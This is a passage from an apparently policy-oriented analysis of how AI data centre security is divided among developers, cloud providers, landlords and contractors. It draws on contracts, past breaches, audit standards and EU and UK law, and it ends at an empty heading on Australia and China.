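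The intruder in the 2021 Verkada camera hack came in through a route that Verkada had built for its own staff, so a tamper seal or a unique device key would not have stopped the breach. Least privilege would have helped more, for example by requiring each customer to approve a support session and ending the access afterwards. Customers could do little once the breach had begun. Graham-Cumming (2021) wrote in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* that Cloudflare, an internet company with Verkada cameras in five cities, shut them down in all its offices when it heard the news.

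The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued only the camera maker, Verkada. According to the complaint, customers had no independent way of knowing about the security failures, and Verkada had advertised "best-in-class" protection. That argument is persuasive for the breach itself, since about 80 percent of the customers had 500 or fewer employees and could hardly have audited Verkada's servers. But the customers decided where to put the cameras, and a hospital that had kept them away from patients' beds would have exposed less.

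A court approved a settlement with Verkada on 4 September 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) requires the company to run a security programme for 20 years, with an outside assessment every two years. Verkada must also test its networks for vulnerabilities every four months and require staff who can access personal data to use a second login factor. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the settlement, and has since said it disagrees with them.

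The company also paid a $2.95 million civil penalty for marketing emails that broke US spam rules, but it paid no fine for the camera breach.

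## How do contracts divide responsibility?

Verkada's customers could not inspect the servers their cameras depended on. A developer that rents accelerators likewise cannot inspect its cloud provider's locks and firmware, so the two companies agree in advance who will do each security task and who will pay if something goes wrong. Cloud providers publish a general outline of this division, called the shared responsibility model, but a court would enforce the version in the contract.

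### From an owned building to a finished AI service

A company that runs AI models in its own building is responsible for all of its security, from the guards to the encryption. If it rents, some of these tasks pass to the companies it rents from.

| Task | Own building | Colocation | Rented servers | Managed platform | Finished AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and supply power | Customer | Site operator | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Service provider |
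| Maintain servers and drives | Customer | Customer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Service provider |
| Update the operating system | Customer | Customer | Customer | Cloud provider | Service provider |
| Secure the application | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Service provider |
| Control accounts and choose what data goes in | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

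Equinix rents out space in more than 240 data centres, and its *Shared Responsibility Model* leaves colocation customers responsible for most of the technology. Customers can hand over more of this responsibility by buying additional services. If they buy the managed private cloud, for example, Equinix secures everything up to the software that divides servers into virtual machines.

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides responsibility by type of service. A customer that rents servers looks after the operating system, network controls, applications and data. On a managed platform, Microsoft takes over the operating system, and in a finished service it takes over the application too. Customers are always responsible for their data, devices and accounts. For AI services, Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* adds that the company secures the infrastructure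 and model hosting, while customers protect the sensitive data they enter and comply with the regulations that apply to them.

Cloud providers that specialise in AI divide responsibility in much the same way. Under CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company secures its buildings, networks, servers and platform software, and clients secure their own applications, data and operating systems.

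These outlines name only two parties, but a cloud provider may lease its hall from a landlord. The guards it promised its customers then work for someone else, and a second contract, between the provider and the landlord, determines what they do. Customers usually cannot read that contract.

### More roles for AI

A hospital might buy an application that summarises letters, built on one company's model and running on another company's platform. To cover such arrangements, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, publishes a voluntary list of security controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) had 243 controls in 18 areas and assigned them among five roles:

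- The model provider trains the model and distributes it.
- The orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to customers' systems.
- The application provider builds the product that summarises letters.
- The AI customer, here the hospital, uses the product.
- The cloud service provider supplies the underlying servers and storage.

The same control can mean different work for each role. For example, all providers need an audit policy. For model providers, that policy covers the choice of training data and the model's design and testing (Cloud Security Alliance, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, 2026). For orchestrated service providers, it covers the systems that run the model and their connections to other software (Cloud Security Alliance, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*).

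The matrix has no separate role for the site operator or equipment vendors, whom the cloud service provider has to manage as its own suppliers. A hospital could fill in every column and still not know who controls the door to the data hall or who repairs firmware flaws.

According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Wiley Rein, NIST's draft on AI data centres treats responsibility as shared among operators, tenants and model owners but puts more emphasis on the operators' obligations. Because the draft does not cover the building, its "operator" will often be the cloud provider rather than the landlord.

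Some of these obligations are poorly suited to a cloud provider. Guo and Tomlinson write that operators need records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. A cloud provider can record who opened a file, but only the developer knows how it used the file in training. The draft is voluntary, though Wiley Rein points out that earlier NIST publications became requirements in government contracts. If this one does too, the final version should name the party that must keep each record.

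### A missing drive

Suppose a developer rents whole servers from a cloud provider. The cloud provider leases its hall from a site operator and also pays the operator to replace broken parts. The operator uses technicians from a contractor. A technician arrives with a valid work order, replaces a failed drive, then removes a working drive from the next slot and leaves with it, taking a complete checkpoint.

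| Duty | Who has it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vet the technician | The contractor does the check, the site operator requires it, and the cloud provider answers to the developer for both | The developer never learns who the technician is |
| Lock the rack | The cloud provider, or the site operator if it keeps the keys | A valid work order opens the lock |
| Encrypt the drive | The developer, which controls the software on the server | Each company assumes that the other has done it |
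| Notice the loss | The cloud provider, which monitors the hardware | A missing drive looks like another failed one |
| Tell the others | The contractor tells the site operator, which tells the cloud provider, which tells the developer. The developer tells its customers and, where the law requires it, the authorities | Each company waits until its deadline |
| Pay | Each company compensates its own customer, up to the limit in their contract | The limits are far below the loss |

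This is a plausible division for rented servers, but a contract can change any row. CoreWeave has published two of its contracts, with parts blacked out, through the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and they differ on encryption. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare servers and requires OpenAI to secure its own software and data. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, covers a wider range of services and requires CoreWeave's security programme to include encryption of stored data.

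Encryption matters most in this example. If the developer encrypted the drive and kept the key elsewhere, the technician has stolen hardware worth perhaps a few thousand dollars. If nobody encrypted it, the companies have to work out who pays for the stolen checkpoint.

### Finding out what happened

Notice periods determine how soon the developer hears of the theft. OpenAI has to tell CoreWeave about a security incident within 72 hours of learning of it. CoreWeave has to tell OpenAI "without undue delay", and the exact deadline is redacted in the published contract. In the example, the news has to pass through three contracts. If each allows 72 hours and every company uses all of it, the developer hears nine days after the contractor realises something is wrong. If the cloud provider instead discovers the loss at its next stock check, months could pass before anyone knows.

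An audit right lets a customer, or an inspector it chooses, check the provider's security before anything goes wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* has auditors confirm that a customer's contracts set audit requirements for its vendors. Large cloud providers rarely let ordinary customers inspect their data centres and offer reports from outside auditors instead.

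CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask about the security standards CoreWeave uses and test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses. OpenAI must give CoreWeave the results and generally keep them confidential, so it usually can't warn CoreWeave's other customers about a flaw it finds.

A flow-down clause passes a provider's duties to its subcontractors. Meta's agreement requires CoreWeave to make each subcontractor expressly accept the duties that apply to it. OpenAI's makes CoreWeave liable for what its subcontractors do "as if they were the actions and inactions of CoreWeave". A careful customer would want both. If a subcontractor's technician steals a drive, Meta's wording means the technician's employer had a duty to protect it, while OpenAI's gives the customer a large company to sue. But any company in the chain can fail to pass a duty on. If the site operator's agreement with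 its contractor leaves out staff vetting, the customer may learn of the omission only after a theft.

### Working out who pays

The most common remedy is a service credit, in which the provider returns part of the fee if a service is unavailable for longer than the contract permits. A promise of 99.9 percent availability, for example, permits about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The developer would receive little or no credit for the missing drive, because the service as a whole kept running.

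For other losses, the contract usually sets a liability cap. The standard AWS agreement (2026) limits each side's liability to what the customer paid, over the previous 12 months, for the services that gave rise to the claim. Suppose a developer pays AWS $40 million a year for computing and $600,000 for storage. If the storage service caused the loss, the cap is $600,000. The agreement also excludes lost profits and "the value of your content", so the developer could not claim the checkpoint's value even if the cap were higher.

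Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate better terms. Both CoreWeave contracts have a separate liability cap for security failures, though CoreWeave blacked out the amounts. The OpenAI agreement does not cap liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, including a subcontractor's, or for breaches of confidentiality.

A dispute over the missing drive might therefore depend on how a court classified the theft. If the cloud provider had left the rack unlocked through ordinary carelessness, it would have breached its security standards, and the security cap would apply. If the court treated the technician's theft as the contractor's wilful misconduct, there would be no cap. The provider would reply that the technician was acting for himself, not for his employer. The developer could also argue that losing the checkpoint was a breach of confidentiality. CoreWeave's agreement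 with Meta rules out that argument by stating that a breach of the security duties does not count as a breach of confidentiality.

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims by outsiders. If the drive also held medical records and the patients sued the developer, an indemnity could make the cloud provider pay. CoreWeave gave OpenAI this protection for incidents caused by CoreWeave's breach of the security standards. If OpenAI's security also failed, each company would bear the share set by a court or by agreement. Meta's earlier contract has a much narrower indemnity, mainly for claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property. AWS's standard terms cover customers only for intellectual property claims, and customers must cover AWS for claims arising from their use of the service.

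The table below shows the payments in the example if the theft costs the developer $50 million, the contracts allow it to claim the whole sum, and the caps are $10 million for the cloud provider, $2 million for the site operator and $1 million for the contractor.

| Company | Receives | Pays | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10 million from the cloud provider | Nothing | $40 million |
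| Cloud provider | $2 million from the site operator | $10 million | $8 million |
| Site operator | $1 million from the contractor | $2 million | $1 million |
| Contractor | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

The contractor employed the technician who committed the theft and bears 2 percent of the loss, while the developer bears 80 percent. The developer has no contract with the site operator or the contractor, so it probably has no claim against either. It could sue the technician, but the technician probably could not pay $40 million.

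### Does each duty reach a company able to perform it?

Defenders of shared responsibility say that each duty should go to the company able to perform it. Only someone at the site can search a technician's bag, and only the developer knows which drive holds a checkpoint. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, also calls for exactly one accountable party for every activity, because two companies that share a task may both fail to do it.

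The missing drive partly supports the defenders. The developer could have encrypted the drive at little cost and without anyone's help, which would have made the theft almost harmless. But it could not have checked whether the contractor vetted the technician.

Contracts can also leave duties unassigned. CoSAI warns that separate contracts create blind spots and that companies blame each other after an incident. Responsibility is hard to divide even in CoSAI's own table. For rented infrastructure, the table marks every layer as both fully the customer's responsibility and managed by the provider, which contradicts the rule of one accountable party.

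CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI can similarly leave it unclear who leads an investigation. CoreWeave leads for incidents in its own systems, and OpenAI leads for incidents in the environment it runs on them. A stolen drive is CoreWeave's hardware with OpenAI's data on it, so either company could claim the lead or leave it to the other.

Contracts can also make customers responsible for data they can't erase. Equinix, for example, makes customers responsible for removing their data from its services, but a customer that rents a server can't erase a drive that has stopped responding to commands. Only someone with access to the rack can destroy it, so the contract should make the provider destroy failed drives and send the customer proof.

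### Capital One and Snowflake

In March 2019, an intruder copied data about roughly 106 million people from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which let the intruder send requests through it to an internal AWS service that gives servers temporary login credentials. The credentials gave access to far more data than the firewall needed. Capital One learned of the theft four months later from an outsider's email.

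AWS blamed the bank's configuration and said its own infrastructure had not failed. But in October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that the company knew about this kind of attack and that its competitors had already added a defence. AWS released a more secure version of the service the next month, but customers had to switch to it themselves.

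A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million in 2020. Customers sued Capital One and Amazon, and a judge let some claims against Amazon proceed. Capital One agreed to pay $190 million to settle, so no court decided how to divide the blame.

Capital One could have prevented most of the damage by giving the firewall fewer permissions, and the shared responsibility model clearly made that Capital One's job. But only AWS could make the internal service safer for all its customers at once. A rule that assigns each duty to the company able to perform it does not settle who is responsible when either company could have stopped the attack, or who must make the default settings safe.

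In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of companies that stored data with the cloud provider Snowflake. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated with Snowflake, told about 165 organisations that they might have been affected. It found no breach of Snowflake's own systems, and the accounts the criminals entered did not use multi-factor authentication. Snowflake made customers responsible for their logins, but it did not give administrators a simple way to require multi-factor authentication for all their users until July 2024, after the thefts. A provider that assigns a duty to its customers should also give them the tools to perform it.

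### The case for and against caps

Providers have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A company that earns $600,000 a year from a storage contract could not risk a $50 million loss at that price. Without caps, it would have to charge everyone more, including customers whose data is worth little. The customer also knows better than the provider what its data is worth, and can encrypt or insure it accordingly.

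But a cap also gives the provider less reason to prevent a theft. Suppose that searching everyone who leaves the hall costs $300,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of the $50 million theft from 2 percent to 1 percent. The searches would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses a year, which is more than they cost. However, the cloud provider would lose only $8 million in a theft after the site operator pays its share. The searches would save the provider an average of only $80,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to pay for them.

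The developer could pay for the searches itself. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI treats a request for stricter security as a new feature, which OpenAI can buy at cost plus a margin. The developer would still need a way to check that the guards carried out the searches.

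## What do standards and audits prove?

A developer that pays for extra bag searches usually has to rely on a certificate or an auditor's report to know that the guards carry them out. The common certificates and reports cover quite different things.

### What the main standards cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to list its risks, decide how to treat each one, assign responsibility for the work and check the results. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company may leave out any that it can justify as unnecessary. An outside certification body audits this process, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and returns each year for a smaller audit. The certificate shows that the company has a working process for handling the risks it has identified, but the controls it chose may still be weak. Each certificate also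 covers only a stated scope, so a provider could certify its head office and ten data centres but leave out the one that holds a customer's servers.

A SOC 2 report contains an opinion from an accountant, who acts as auditor under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and controls, and the auditor judges them against a set of security criteria. The company can add criteria for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is more useful because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A cloud provider that rents its data centre may leave the landlord's controls out of its report, in which case a customer who wants to know about the building's guards also needs the landlord's report.

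NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls and enhancements. Many contain blanks, such as how often to scan for malicious software, which each organisation fills in. A companion document, SP 800-53B, selects baseline controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. FedRAMP, the US programme for cloud services sold to federal agencies, fills in many of the blanks so that an assessor can test the controls. It requires a new assessment every year. For moderate and high systems, this includes an attempted break-in over the network. A government official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. TechTarget reports that FedRAMP 20x, an initiative introduced in early 2025, is meant to help agencies adopt outside technology faster.

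EN 50600, a European standard, and ISO/IEC 22237, the international series that grew out of it, set requirements for a data centre building's construction, power, cooling, cabling and physical security. The owner chooses an availability class from 1 to 4 and gives each area a protection class. A site in availability class 3, for example, must keep running while staff repair one of its power paths, but even class 4 does not rule out a fire that destroys the building.

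Suppliers often need several of these documents to get a contract. Coalfire, which sells security assessments, lists ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53 baselines among the requirements that leading AI companies set for their vendors.

### Testing whether leavers lose their badges

Suppose a site operator has a rule that a badge must stop working within 24 hours of its holder leaving the company, and 400 people leave in a year. The auditor reads the rule and interviews the person who applies it. The auditor then gets a list of leavers from the personnel department, picks 25 names and compares each person's last day with the time the door system disabled the badge.

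If 8 of the 400 badges still work, 2 percent of the removals have failed. The chance that the sample of 25 names contains none of the failures is approximately 0.98^25, or about 60 percent, using the earlier formula for inspecting servers, (1 − p)^n.

| Share of leavers whose badges still work | Chance of a miss, 25 checked | 60 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 55% |
| 2 in 100 | 60% | 30% |
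| 5 in 100 | 28% | 5% |
| 10 in 100 | 7% | 0.2% |

As with the servers, a small sample can easily miss a few exceptions, and an intruder needs only one working badge.

A larger sample would still leave out people who are missing from the list. The technician who stole the drive in the earlier example worked for a contractor, so the site operator's personnel department may never have had his name. A better test is to list every working badge in the door system and check that each belongs to a current employee or contractor. A computer can do this every night.

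Guo and Tomlinson recommend automated logging and continuous compliance checks for AI data centres. They write that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", while data and models at an AI site change constantly. These measures would catch the 8 forgotten badges but not a badge that someone had lent to a friend, because the records would look normal.

A company can get a favourable SOC 2 opinion even when the auditor finds failures. The auditor lists these exceptions with the company's explanation, and judges whether the company met the criteria despite them. Customers should therefore read the test results as well as the opinion. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not list exceptions.

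The audited company also chooses and pays the auditor. The audit firm Schellman advertises that it works with 7 of the top 10 data centre operators in the United States. Professional rules require auditors to be independent, but an auditor known for harsh reports could still lose clients.

### Six gaps for AI training

An auditor can only test what a standard includes. For its February 2026 gap analysis, FAI surveyed the most widely used standards, including all those above except FedRAMP and the two building standards. It looked for places where their assumptions about network design, inspection points and visibility do not fit AI training. It considered only single-owner, single-tenant sites that train frontier models, and tried not to depend on any one maker's hardware.

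| Gap | Why existing standards fit badly |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | They concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a site, while most training traffic stays inside |
| Management plane | One compromise can spread across a whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | There are more components to trust, and so few vendors that buyers have little leverage |
| Checkpoints | The standards do too little to control access to them and keep them unaltered |
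| Detection and response | Office monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a cluster wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security | Few standards outside classified work ask for enough protection against leaking radio signals |

FAI finds that the standards work well in the environments they were written for, and that many of their controls still apply. Some of the gaps also come from the choice of controls. For instance, SP 800-53 has a control against leaking electromagnetic signals, but none of the three baselines includes it, so an organisation has to add it itself.

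FAI also finds that the industry has no common terms for incidents such as weight theft or a poisoned checkpoint. This makes it harder for companies to compare incidents or rehearse a response. FAI recommends agreeing on a list of incident types and writing a response plan for each.

FAI compared documents and did not try to break into a certified site, so its findings do not show how easily an attacker could exploit the gaps. It also left out shared sites, and therefore rented clusters, where a developer depends most on other companies' audits.

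### Two drafts for AI data centres

FAI recommends writing an overlay, a document that starts from the high baseline in SP 800-53B and specifies where AI clusters need something different. NIST and the SL5 Task Force are both building on the SP 800-53 catalogue, but their drafts have different purposes.

| | NIST's SP 800-239 | The SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Yang Guo of NIST's Computer Security Division and Bennett Tomlinson of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Lisa Thiergart and five others for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 |
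| What it covers | The computing environment | Buildings, hardware, networks, staff and suppliers, where preparation takes years |
| What it contains | Threats, gaps and basic recommendations | An overlay of SP 800-53 controls with added guidance |
| Latest version | Initial public draft, 27 July 2026 | Version 0.1, March 2026 |
| What it leaves for later | Detailed controls, the building, its control systems, the supply chain and staff | Most controls from existing high-security baselines |

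SP 800-239 resulted from the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. IAPS had proposed that NIST's Computer Security Division and CAISI write a standard together, with help from the defence and homeland security departments. The comment period on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published the comments or a later version.

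Because the draft has no list of controls, no auditor can assess a site against it. Writing that list could take years. For scientific supercomputers, NIST published a threat analysis in 2024, a draft overlay in May 2025 and the final overlay in May 2026. At the same pace, detailed guidelines for AI data centres would not be final before late 2028, too late to shape the buildings that the SL5 Task Force wants ready by 2028 or 2029.

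NIST also has to decide how strict to be. Guo and colleagues based the supercomputer overlay on the moderate baseline, one step below the baseline FAI recommends for AI training. SP 800-239 does not specify which of the two to use.

The Task Force began with items that take a long time, so that developers could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues drew on a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI developers and colocation companies. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note in the draft that this does not imply endorsement. An unofficial copy of an SL5 Task Force (2026) page, marked as updated on 4 June, still lists the version as 0.1.

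A company could meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still fall well short of SL5, because the draft leaves most ordinary high-security controls to future revisions. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and how far protected areas may share power, cooling and fire suppression. The most important open question for an audit is whether approval of the finished building by the company's own security chief gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. Customers would have much better reason to believe the result if someone outside the company approved the building.

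More standards may follow. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July at which Jair Aguirre of RAND presented an SL3 standard and Tomlinson presented a framework for AI data centre security. Until these are ready, ordinary standards give only a rough guide to RAND's levels. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that RAND's recommendations include NIST's SP 800-171 or an equivalent at SL3, and standards for high-impact systems at SL4. Both levels also require other measures.

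### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

In September 2013, the US retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, intruders used a refrigeration contractor's login to get into its network and stole some 40 million card numbers. Microsoft's cloud services had ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and FedRAMP authorisations when a Chinese group forged login tokens in 2023.

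These cases show that certified companies can suffer serious breaches, but not whether they suffer fewer than others. Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had investigated for card data breaches over ten years had fully complied with the card standard when it was breached. This is weaker evidence for the value of compliance than it seems, because investigators who search a company thoroughly after a breach will nearly always find some lapse, and companies that haven't been breached rarely face such a search.

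The evidence for the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies five basic kinds of technical control, is more encouraging. The UK government reported in 2024 that organisations with these controls made 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The scheme may account for only part of the difference, because careful organisations are more likely to seek certification. Most claims also follow attacks by ordinary criminals, so the figure is a poor guide to how well a certified site would resist an attack by a state.

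A similar comparison would be difficult for AI data centres because large operators commonly hold several certificates, which leaves few uncertified sites to compare them with. Some thefts may also go uncounted, since a company may never notice that someone has copied its model weights.

Some published percentages that sound like measurements of security are assessments of documents. Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) defined a "Compliance-Security Gap Percentage" for three AI governance frameworks. Five researchers audited the texts line by line, and four industry experts checked their work. Such an audit can show what a framework leaves out, but it does not measure how often companies that follow the framework suffer breaches.

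### Checking controls or attempting a break-in

Many companies want governments to adapt existing catalogues of security controls. This was the most common position when NIST asked for comments on securing AI agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft both took it. They already have staff, software and auditors for NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so an overlay that adapts it to AI agents would be cheaper for them than a new standard. It would also be quicker, because auditors would need to learn only the changes.

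There is also a good technical case for this. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares SP 800-53 with the Cloud Security Alliance's 243 AI controls. It puts average coverage at 74.4 percent and rates coverage as full or substantial for 198 of the controls. The ratings are expert judgements about wording, but they suggest that a standard written from scratch would repeat much of SP 800-53.

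Critics reply that an audit mostly shows whether a company follows its own procedures, and that only an attempted break-in can test whether they stop intruders. A 2023 test by CISA supports them. Its team entered a US federal agency's network through an unpatched server and went unnoticed for about five months, even though federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53.

A physical drill can be just as revealing. If an auditor has confirmed that a site requires guards to respond within 300 seconds, someone can test whether they do by setting off an alarm without warning and timing the response.

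A failed break-in is harder to interpret. Four testers who spend three weeks on a site have far less time and money than the ten professionals RAND assumes at SL3, let alone the 1,000 people it assumes at SL5. If they fail, the site may be safe from opportunistic hackers, but their failure is weak evidence that it could stop a spy agency. Testers also have to avoid interrupting a training run, which may put the most important systems off limits. And like an audit, a test covers the site only as it was that month.

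*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and outlined several options for AI developers. Government-enforced standards, with government inspections and penetration tests, were rated "high" for security. A programme for companies that sell AI to federal agencies, which would use outside auditors and vulnerability scans, was rated "medium". An industry certification scheme with similar checks was rated "medium-low". These ratings are the researchers' judgements. The government-enforced standards would also cover more companies and have more legal force, so their rating does not show how much the penetration tests add.

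Control catalogues and testing work best together, as in FedRAMP. A catalogue makes it less likely that a site will overlook contractors' badges, and a test can reveal that the badge readers are easy to fool. For a site that holds frontier weights, it would make sense to audit every control and spend the testing budget on the few that protect the weights directly, such as management-plane controls and limits on outgoing data.

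A security test also needs approval from someone with the authority to give it. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire to test the security of court buildings, and two of the company's employees entered a county courthouse at night. The county sheriff had them arrested for burglary because the county owned the building and had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2020. Similarly, a developer in a colocation building can invite testers to attack its own servers but needs the landlord's written permission before they test the building's doors.

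## What does the law require, and who enforces it?

Legal duties, unlike certificates and contracts, apply whether or not a company agrees to them. The European Union, Britain, Australia, China and the United States each spread these duties over several laws. A company may fall under one law because it rents out data centre space, another because banks depend on it and a third because it trains powerful AI models.

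### Cloud providers and landlords in the EU

The EU's main cybersecurity law is the Network and Information Systems Directive (NIS2), which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, drinking water and health, and explicitly includes cloud and data centre service providers. It generally applies to companies in these sectors that have at least 50 employees, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. AI data centres employ few people, so many will be covered because of their finances.

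NIS2 requires companies to manage risks from "all hazards", which include fires and break-ins as well as hacking. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 gives cloud and data centre providers more detailed instructions. They must protect their power, cooling and communications against failure, guard against fire and flooding, control who enters, and monitor their premises. They must also test these measures. Like RAND's baseline, the regulation doesn't specify how long barriers must hold or how quickly guards must respond. For some requirements, a company may use a different measure if it records why it considers the required one inappropriate.

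A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The regulation defines "significant" differently for each kind of company. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. A data centre provider must report any complete outage, a partial outage lasting over an hour, or an intruder getting into the building. Both must report if a suspected attacker has compromised the confidentiality of data in their service.

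Senior managers must approve the company's security measures, oversee them and take training. National law must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches. In Germany, managers who neglect these duties can owe damages to their own company, but this liability doesn't compensate customers whose data was stolen. If a large company ignores orders to fix a problem, authorities can ask to have its chief executive temporarily banned from holding a management role.

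The maximum fine for "essential" entities, which are mostly large companies, is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the rest, it is at least €7 million or 1.4 percent. A cloud or data centre provider normally answers to the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, not to every country where it has servers. A provider that manages its European security from Brussels would report an intrusion in Frankfurt to the Belgian authorities.

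### Suppliers that banks depend on

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. It also lets the three EU financial supervisory authorities oversee technology suppliers whose failure could endanger the financial system. In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and two large data centre landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty.

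One of the three authorities leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could face a penalty of up to €1 million a day.

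The authorities cannot use that penalty to make a supplier follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier. This would put great pressure on a small supplier, but a regulator might hesitate to order hundreds of banks to leave a major cloud platform, because moving them could cause outages.

DORA also gives banks the shortest reporting deadline among these EU laws. A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. Both time limits apply even if the incident began at a supplier.

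### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

NIS2 and DORA regulate companies for the services they provide. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act instead applies to developers that offer especially capable general-purpose models in the EU. A model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

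Article 55 makes a developer that rents its servers responsible for protecting infrastructure that its cloud provider and landlord control. The act does not require either of them to give the developer access, so the developer has to obtain audit rights and security promises through its contracts.

The act also leaves "adequate" undefined. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply. Under its security chapter, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include both insiders and non-state outsiders. This is close to RAND's SL3. The developer must also consider other attackers it expects, but the code does not explicitly require the goal to cover states.

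The code then lists measures to meet the goal. Developers keep a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can enter data centres, and check for unauthorised devices. They vet staff who could reach the weights and have outsiders test their defences. A developer can use other measures if they achieve the same goal. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since stealing the weaker model would give a thief little advantage.

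The code also sets deadlines where Article 55 requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The inclusion of theft matters because the act's general definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights, and does not mention stolen weights.

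Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Article 55 still binds Meta, which must show in another way that its protection is adequate.

### Britain put data centres on a list first

In September 2024, the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. It promised operators more help in an emergency but gave them no new legal duties. Britain's 2018 cybersecurity regulations already covered cloud providers, but not the companies that rent them space for their servers.

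The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add data centres to the essential services covered by the Network and Information Systems Regulations. A UK government policy paper supports the change by citing a hospital trust that had to spend £1.4 million on technology after an outage. The paper also estimates that 62 percent of large businesses rely on data centre services.

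The bill would apply to data centres that rent out space if their computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt. Seven of Microsoft's 140-kilowatt AI racks draw almost that much, so even a small AI site could qualify. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a data centre that a company runs only for itself. Operators would have to manage their risks under the supervision of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The most serious breaches could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

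The reporting rules resemble those of NIS2. According to Mondaq's *UK to Update Cyber Security Regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, companies would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a report within 72 hours. Data centres would also have to alert customers who may be affected.

The House of Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords on 17 June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). On 10 September, the law firm Gowling WLG described it as still awaiting enactment. Operators will have more time even after it becomes law, because ministers intend to bring the duties into force through secondary legislation and must first write codes of practice, according to the firm's *Regulating data centres*.

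### Australia and China

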